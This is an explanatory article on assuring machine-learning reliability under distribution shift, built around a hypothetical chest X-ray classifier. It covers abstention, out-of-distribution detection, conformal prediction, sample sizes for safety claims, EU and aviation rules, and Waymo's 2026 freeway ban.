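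Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. If an error costs E and a radiologist's reading costs W, answering with a probability p of being right costs (1 − p)E on average. The model should therefore answer only when

p > 1 − W/E

If an error costs 20 times as much as a human reading, the model should answer only when it is at least 95% confident. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970. An overconfident model would pass the threshold too often, even if it ranked its answers perfectly from most to least likely to be correct.

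### Confident errors after a shift

Withholding works only if wrong answers tend to have low confidence. Suppose hospital B has the same cases as hospital A, except that 150 X-rays show a form of pneumonia that was absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier labels all 150 healthy, and these answers are among its 400 most confident.

| Cases answered | Errors at hospital A | Error rate at A | Errors at hospital B | Error rate at B |
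|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 250 | 25% |
| 800 | 30 | 3.75% | 180 | 22.5% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 152 | 38% |

The threshold that worked at hospital A also removes 70 errors at hospital B, but leaves 180. A much stricter threshold raises the error rate among the answered cases, because it withholds correct answers and keeps the confident errors.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two small language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a customer's message. They wanted at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong. To set a threshold, they tried candidates on labelled examples, from strict to lenient, and stopped when they could no longer be 90% confident that the error rate was below 10%. With 100 answered examples, a threshold passes with five errors, which put the upper limit on the true error rate at 9.1%, but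 fails with six, which raise the limit to 10.3%.

This procedure guarantees the target only for data like the labelled examples. The researchers ran 27 tests on each model, covering nine shifted conditions and three training runs. When the score was the model's highest probability, the smaller model exceeded 10% in 15 tests and the larger one in five. A score that also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options reduced these counts to five and three. On banking questions and financial news posts, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% in which it was most confident.

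The system also often answered when no option was right. When Saeed and colleagues deleted the correct option from some questions, the smaller model withheld 36% of its answers and the larger one 17%, using the better score. With a target of 5% errors, their full system never exceeded the limit, but only because it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger.

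Stricter thresholds help more when the system switches to them after a monitor of the whole stream raises an alarm. On exam questions from unfamiliar subjects, this switch cut the share of simulated streams with more than 10% errors from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, 56.6% of the findings that the DenseNet-121 flagged in Hanoi were false. Withholding the less confident half of its flags lowered this only to 42.1%.

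### The base-rate problem

A hospital could also withhold answers on inputs that an out-of-distribution detector flags. Detection scores are a poor guide to how useful the alarms will be, because that depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors with the original ResNet-50. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors missed an average of 42% of unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across detectors and datasets.

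Suppose 100 of 100,000 X-rays are unfamiliar:

- Familiar X-rays raise 5% × 99,900 = 4,995 alarms.
- Unfamiliar X-rays raise 58% × 100 = 58 alarms.

A radiologist would review about 5,050 X-rays to find 58 unfamiliar ones, or one in 87, and the other 42 unfamiliar X-rays would go to the classifier. Even a detector that caught all 100 would raise 4,995 false alarms, so only one alarm in 51 would be real. If the detector caught 58, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.06% for half of the alarms to be real, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the unfamiliar X-rays.

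The same detector is more useful if unfamiliar X-rays are common. If they make up 10,000 of the 100,000, it raises 4,500 false alarms and 5,800 real ones, so 56% of its alarms are real. The total roughly doubles to 10,300, which would alert the hospital to a change. In the earlier case, the 100 unfamiliar X-rays add only 58 alarms to an expected total of about 5,000, which varies by about 70 either way by chance alone.

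### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the standard version. For sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, hospital A could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 labelled X-rays that the classifier did not train on, called the calibration set.
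2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer looked unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q.
4. For a new X-ray, score every possible answer in the same way and output each one whose score is at most q.

For n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and a permitted miss rate of 10%, that is position 0.9 × 100 = 90.

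If q is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with 95% for "healthy" and 5% for "pneumonia" gets the set {healthy}, and one with 60% and 40% gets both answers. If q were 0.3, the second patient would get an empty set, because neither answer reaches 70%. A hospital could have a radiologist check every patient whose set is empty or has two answers. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) also distinguishes sets with one answer, two answers and no answer, for models that predict whether a patient will die.

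The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new X-ray comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the set contains the right answer. This holds no matter how bad the classifier is, although a bad one will often give a set containing every possible answer.

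The guarantee requires the new cases and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. It can fail badly when the patients change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for kidney disease, with a target that their sets contain the right answer for 90% of patients. The sets did so for 80% to 98% of patients in the original test data, but for only 21% to 25% in a different cohort, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking one of the two answers at random.

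In conformal prediction, coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the truth, averaged over all cases. If it is 93% for nine tenths of patients and 63% for the rest, the average is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, true coverage varies from one calibration set to another around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

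Single answers can be unreliable even when coverage is high. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get both possible answers, which always include the right one, and the other 500 get a single answer, which is wrong for 100 of them. Coverage is 90%, but a doctor who acts on the single answers will be wrong 20% of the time. Saeed and colleagues saw this when their models answered only if the conformal set held one option. Under distribution shift, the smaller model answered 54% of questions and got 24.5% of those wrong. The larger one answered 74% and got 12.1% of those wrong.

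A related method, conformal risk control, limits other kinds of error. It sets the threshold so that the average of a chosen loss stays below a limit (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026). For a classifier that lists the findings on an X-ray, the loss could be the share of a patient's true findings that the list leaves out. The method also requires exchangeable cases.

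### Coverage for each group

Prediction sets that include the right answer for 90% of patients on average can still leave it out for every patient with a particular disease. Suppose the calibration set has 90 healthy patients and nine with pneumonia, and all nine have higher scores than any healthy patient. The cutoff, which is the 90th smallest score, is then the highest score among the healthy patients, so the sets include the right answer for every healthy patient in the calibration set and for none with pneumonia.

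*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two remedies. Group-balanced conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each group, such as bedside patients, and works only when each new patient's group is known. Class-conditional conformal prediction calculates a separate threshold for each possible correct answer. Because a new patient's correct answer is unknown, the method compares "pneumonia" with the threshold from pneumonia patients and "healthy" with the threshold from healthy patients.

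Both remedies need enough cases in each group. For 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets no finite threshold, so its sets contain every answer. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of predictions for Alzheimer's patients, found that the average hid inadequate coverage in high-risk groups. Its corrections raised coverage to the target in these groups, except in the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases, and in some rare combinations of traits.

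A hospital may not know which groups to name, so Zhou and colleagues train a second model, the audit model, to predict when the classifier will be wrong. They train it on a small labelled sample from where the classifier will be used. One version of their method then calculates separate thresholds for cases that the audit model rates reliable and unreliable. They tested the method on tissue slides, 90% from the training hospital and 10% from another. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage on average but fell well short on slides where the classifier was often wrong. The audited versions raised coverage on those slides with sets of similar size. But the audited versions need labels from the new mix of patients, and the audit model is poor when there are very few.

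No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible patient without strong assumptions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that such guarantees require developers to specify the kinds of shift they expect, and that one such method produced much larger prediction sets than necessary.

### Correcting for a shift

Suppose that at hospital A, a model's prediction sets contain the correct answer for 93% of patients under 70 and 63% of older patients. Older patients make up 10% of the hospital's patients, so average coverage is 90%. At hospital B, they make up 40%. If the same threshold gives the same coverage within each age group there, average coverage falls to 0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 63% = 81%.

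Weighted conformal prediction corrects this by giving the calibration cases the same weights as in recalibration, 4 for each patient over 70 and two thirds for each younger one. The threshold becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with an allowance for the new case's own weight. This brings average coverage at hospital B back to 90%, although older patients may still have lower coverage than younger ones. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the guarantee assumes covariate shift, calibration data that include cases like all those at hospital B, and correct weights, which developers usually have to estimate.

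Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that weighting also makes the threshold less stable. In the example, ten older patients in every 100 carry 40% of the weight, so 100 weighted cases give a threshold only about as stable as 50 unweighted ones would.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) measured how often different methods exceeded a permitted miss rate of 10% in 10,000 simulated trials with a shift towards noisier inputs. Methods that ignored the shift exceeded the limit in 85% and 92% of trials. Ordinary weighting kept the average miss rate at 9.5% but exceeded the limit in 43% of trials. A more cautious weighted method exceeded it in 5%, but its answer ranges were about 40% wider than those of the methods that ignored the shift. The simulation had a single input variable, which makes the weights much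 easier to estimate than for X-rays.

If the new hospital's images have no labels, developers can calibrate with the classifier's own answers on them. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) gives lower bounds on coverage for this approach, which depend on the classifier's errors and the size of the shift. In tests on small images, the paper's method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. If the classifier confidently calls sick patients healthy, though, the calibration will count them as easy healthy cases.

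None of these corrections helps under semantic shift, because a set can contain only answers that the classifier knows.

### What people do with the withheld cases

Selective risk leaves out the errors that people make on withheld cases. If radiologists misread 10% of the 200 X-rays for which hospital A withholds the model's answer, those 20 errors plus the model's 30 errors on the other X-rays make 50. Researchers often estimate such totals by simulation, assuming that people handle a withheld case as they would if there were no model.

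Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases, drawn from 45 hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They read three cases without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all of a model's predictions or to see some replaced by the message "the model defers to you". The researchers knew the diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system.

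The table covers only the predictions that the researchers withheld from one group and showed to the other, as well as the same kind of decision made without a model.

| | No model | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Difficulty rating, from 1 to 4 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

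Clinicians who saw wrong predictions often followed them, and their accuracy fell by 12 points. Withholding the predictions recovered five of those points, leaving a gap that was not statistically significant. It also brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level, but clinicians still missed significantly more needed treatments than they did without a model. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean the disease was absent, although all of them had confirmed they understood it did not. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn attention to other diseases.

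Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group had more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

The study used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. This is close to a best case, since a real system would let confident errors through. On the other hand, every clinician read the cases without a model first, so tiredness could explain part of the later drop. The confidence intervals are also wide, and the one for accuracy with predictions withheld runs from 40% to 69%. The study did not report how long clinicians took, so the slightly higher difficulty ratings are its only direct measure of workload.

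The missed treatments are the main warning for a hospital that plans to hand doubtful X-rays to radiologists. The hospital could have radiologists read the same sample of X-rays with and without the notice that the model has withheld its answer, and compare how many cases of disease they miss.

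## From the methods to a claim of assured performance

Suppose hospital B's classifier learned from the X-rays of several hospitals, some with added noise. A detector flags unfamiliar images, and radiologists read every image that the system withholds. The managers now want to claim that the system will perform as they require. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The developers have described the conditions of use, and their tests cover those conditions.
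2. The robustness seen in the tests carries over to use.
3. The system flags inputs from outside the described conditions.
4. The response to a flag is safe.
5. Therefore, the system will perform as required.

The hospital relies on the tests for X-rays that fall within the described conditions, and on the flags and what happens after a flag for all other X-rays.

### Describing the conditions of use

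Engineers call the described conditions the operational design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developers define it as a set of parameters, each with a permitted range. For a camera, these might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Hospital B's list might cover patients' ages, scanner models, image brightness and whether the patient was in bed.

The list can contain only conditions that somebody thought of. Hospital A's developers would probably have listed brightness long before they suspected that the bedside view mattered. The listed conditions also form many combinations. Ten parameters with five ranges each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, so a test set of 30,000 images would cover at most about 0.3% of them.

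Developers can still find many failures without testing every combination. Fewer than 100 well-chosen images can include every pair of ranges, and EASA expects specialists to review the list for gaps. Testing pairs will not expose a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a pale image of an elderly patient in bed. One success on a pair also does not establish how often the system will succeed.

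Developers can also narrow the domain, as EASA allows, to ranges in which the model meets its requirements. Hospital B, for example, could exclude bedside X-rays if the classifier does badly on them. This makes the first premise easier to defend, but the hospital then needs a reliable way to keep excluded images away from the classifier. EASA gives no further guidance on how to define these domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method.

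### From test results to use

Models are often robust only to the kinds of change that researchers tested. Training with Gaussian noise improved robustness to shot noise but not to fog, and networks that had similar scores at their training hospitals had very different scores at a new one. A certified radius holds at any hospital, but only for tiny changes to an image. A sceptic can therefore accept all of these results and still doubt that they apply to hospital B.

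The best reply is to test the network on data sampled from where it will be used. If hospital B picks X-rays at random from its own patients and radiologists label them, the test results apply to those patients whatever the network has learned. The problem is that this takes many X-rays.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a system fails on a share p of cases, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. After 3,000 clean trials, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The general upper limit is

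1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Any failure during the test raises the number of trials required, as the table shows.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
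| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Modest requirements are easy to test. To show that the classifier finds at least 90% of edema cases, hospital B needs 29 such cases without a miss. If 2% of its X-rays show edema, that takes about 1,450 X-rays. Showing that the classifier misses fewer than 1 edema case in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases, or about 1.5 million X-rays.

Even a system that meets the stricter requirement will often fail the test. A system that fails once in 30,000 cases has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 285,000 cases, a failure rate 28 times lower than the one claimed.

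The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from real conditions and that the system stays the same. Suppose the 30,000 X-rays come from 3,000 patients with ten images each, and the classifier is either right or wrong about all of a patient's images. The test then contains only 3,000 independent trials, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If only 300 of the 30,000 X-rays were taken at the bedside, each of a different patient, the limit for bedside patients is 1 in 100. If the developers update the network, the count starts again unless they can show that the update did not matter. If radiologists mislabel 1% of images, even a perfect classifier will seem to fail about 300 times in 30,000.

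Testing alone is an impractical way to show that the rarest failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for about 340 years. Engineers can meet such a target by combining parts that fail independently. If two such parts each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and either one can keep the aircraft safe, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Each part then needs only about 96,000 hours of testing without a failure.

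### Flags that fail together with the classifier

Multiplying the failure rates of a classifier and its detector in the same way can be misleading. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 500 of 10,000 X-rays, and the detector missed 10% of unfamiliar images in tests. Multiplying gives 50 unflagged errors, but the 10% was measured on unfamiliar images, and some of the classifier's errors may be on familiar ones.

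The calculation is wrong if both tend to fail on the same images, and there is good reason to expect this. If the classifier's features make a collapsed lung look healthy, a detector that uses the same features will miss it too. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors are collapsed lungs, and the detector misses 90 of them. If it misses 10% of the other 400 errors, 130 errors go unflagged, not 50. The correct formula is

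P(wrong and unflagged) = P(wrong) × P(unflagged, given wrong)

and a test on a different set of unfamiliar images does not measure the last term. If the hospital knows nothing about how the failures overlap, it can assume only that unflagged errors number at most 500, as if it had no detector.

Hospital B can avoid multiplying by counting the X-rays in a random labelled sample that are both misclassified and unflagged. If there are none in 3,000 cases, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the combined failure rate of the classifier and detector. This is the right test, but unfamiliar diseases may be too rare to appear in the sample.

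The developers can also build a detector that uses different information, such as software that reads the scanner model from the image file and flags any model not on the list. This would catch a new scanner even if the network could not distinguish its images from familiar ones, but it would not catch a collapsed lung on a familiar scanner.

### After the flag

A flag prevents harm only if someone responds to it well. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more needed treatments when the model withheld its predictions than when they had no model. Radiologists may also start to skim flagged images if they find that nearly every alarm is false. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerts, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role.

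A fallback does not have to be perfect, but the hospital has to measure its errors. The hospital can do this by including flagged cases in the trial and counting a failure whenever the final decision is wrong, whether the classifier or a radiologist made the error. A simple fallback is also easier to test, and having a radiologist read the X-ray as if there were no model is simpler than showing some of the model's findings and hiding others.

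Some systems cannot pause safely. A radiologist can spend another ten minutes on an X-ray, but a car on a freeway has to act immediately, and stopping in its lane may be more dangerous than driving on.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose hospital B has shown that the classifier fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 X-rays within the described conditions. In the next 100,000 X-rays, 1% fall outside those conditions, and the classifier is wrong about all of these, as it would be with unknown diseases. The detector misses 42% of them, the average for the detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested on the original ResNet-50. Radiologists misread 10% of those it flags.

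- Inside the conditions, 99,000 X-rays produce at most about 10 errors.
- Outside them, 420 errors go unflagged.
- Radiologists misread 58 of the 580 flagged X-rays.

The total is 488 errors, or about 1 in 205. The tested failure rate accounts for only 2% of them, so further testing inside the conditions would achieve almost nothing. A better detector would help, and so would measuring how often unfamiliar X-rays arrive.

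By the same 3/n rule, if radiologists examine 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays and none falls outside the conditions, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do. Even with a useless detector, the 100,000 X-rays would then produce at most about 110 errors, or 1 in 900. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident in the total.

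Hospital B's conclusion should therefore state a failure rate, a level of confidence, and the patients, scanners and period that the evidence covers. Calling performance "assured" without these details goes beyond what the four premises can support. The evidence also stops supporting the claim when the patients or the system change, so the hospital has to keep sampling.

### What laws and standards require

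Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of each, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but sets no numerical thresholds. Developers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and must include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

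Leaving the numbers open makes sense, because a spam filter and a cancer test need different error rates. But a developer could declare a figure that is accurate but unhelpful. For example, the network that missed all but one of the edema cases at Stanford still had a respectable average AUROC there, and Article 15 does not specify which result to declare. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

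These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

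Medical devices fall directly under the EU AI Act, while cars and aircraft mostly do not. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU relies on existing transport law to incorporate the AI requirements for cars and aircraft.

EASA's main guidance for machine learning is the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024. It comes closest to the argument above. Applicants should:

- define the operational design domain, and specify how the system will detect inputs from outside the training distribution;
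- test that the model stays stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, across the whole domain;
- test it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, and on out-of-distribution and adversarial cases;
- use the test data to check the predicted limit on its errors on new data.

None of these objectives sets a pass mark. Applicants take their figures from the safety requirements of the aircraft system that uses the model. EASA notes that formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, seem limited to local evaluations for now.

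EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026 that adds systems operating with no human present, with comments due by 12 August. A separate November 2025 proposal contains detailed specifications that EASA says respond to the AI Act. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward separate requirements for each area of aviation.

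ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a "convincing safety assurance claim". It covers mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. An August 2024 draft had a section on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", which suggests that manufacturers work out their own thresholds. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

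The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural network robustness. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess it. Part 2, from 2023, covers how to choose and apply formal methods. Both parts describe methods, so a developer still has to decide how large a disturbance the network must withstand and on what share of inputs.

All four leave the required failure rate to the developer or to other safety rules. A hospital that buys a compliant system should therefore ask what failure rate the developer chose and how many trials support it.

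### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows that a strong average record can coexist with failure in one known condition. The company claims its technology is safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the cars as relatively safe, with few significant injuries, and the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that their crash rate per million miles was falling.

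On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway service in other states too.

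The crash record and the ban are compatible. If one mile in 10,000 were near a freeway closure, and the injury rate there were ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall injury rate would rise by only 0.09%. Waymo began freeway service only in 2025, so most of its miles were probably on city streets, and the average is weak evidence about freeways. Crash figures also leave out cases where a car drives past workers without hitting anyone, which the DMV had good reason to treat as a hazard.

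Construction closures were a known problem by November. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The DMV said the November incidents occurred after corrective action for the earlier ones. Any tests that supported the return to freeways did not predict performance on the road well enough.

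The recall filing for the earlier incidents bears on the other two premises. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide After California Calls Them An ‘Imminent Hazard’* (2026) quotes the filing as giving two possible faults: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a failure to flag, and the second is a poor response that a better detector would not correct. The statements from Waymo and the DMV do not identify the fault behind the November incidents, so those incidents cannot count as evidence against any particular method.

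The failures were also not independent. Seven cars drove into closed lanes on 18 May, and three entered the closure near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so 100 safe passes through one closure provide much less evidence than safe passes through 100 different closures.

The ban might cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. This objection is serious for city streets, where the evidence for Waymo's cars is strongest and where California let them continue. On freeways the evidence is thinner, and construction workers did not choose to take the risk. Restricting the cars to conditions where their record is good is the same remedy as excluding bedside X-rays from hospital B's domain.

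The cars can return once Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but the published condition does not include a failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with real closures and no failures. It plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. These tests could supply the encounters safely, if Waymo counts as a failure each time a specialist has to stop the car from entering a closure.
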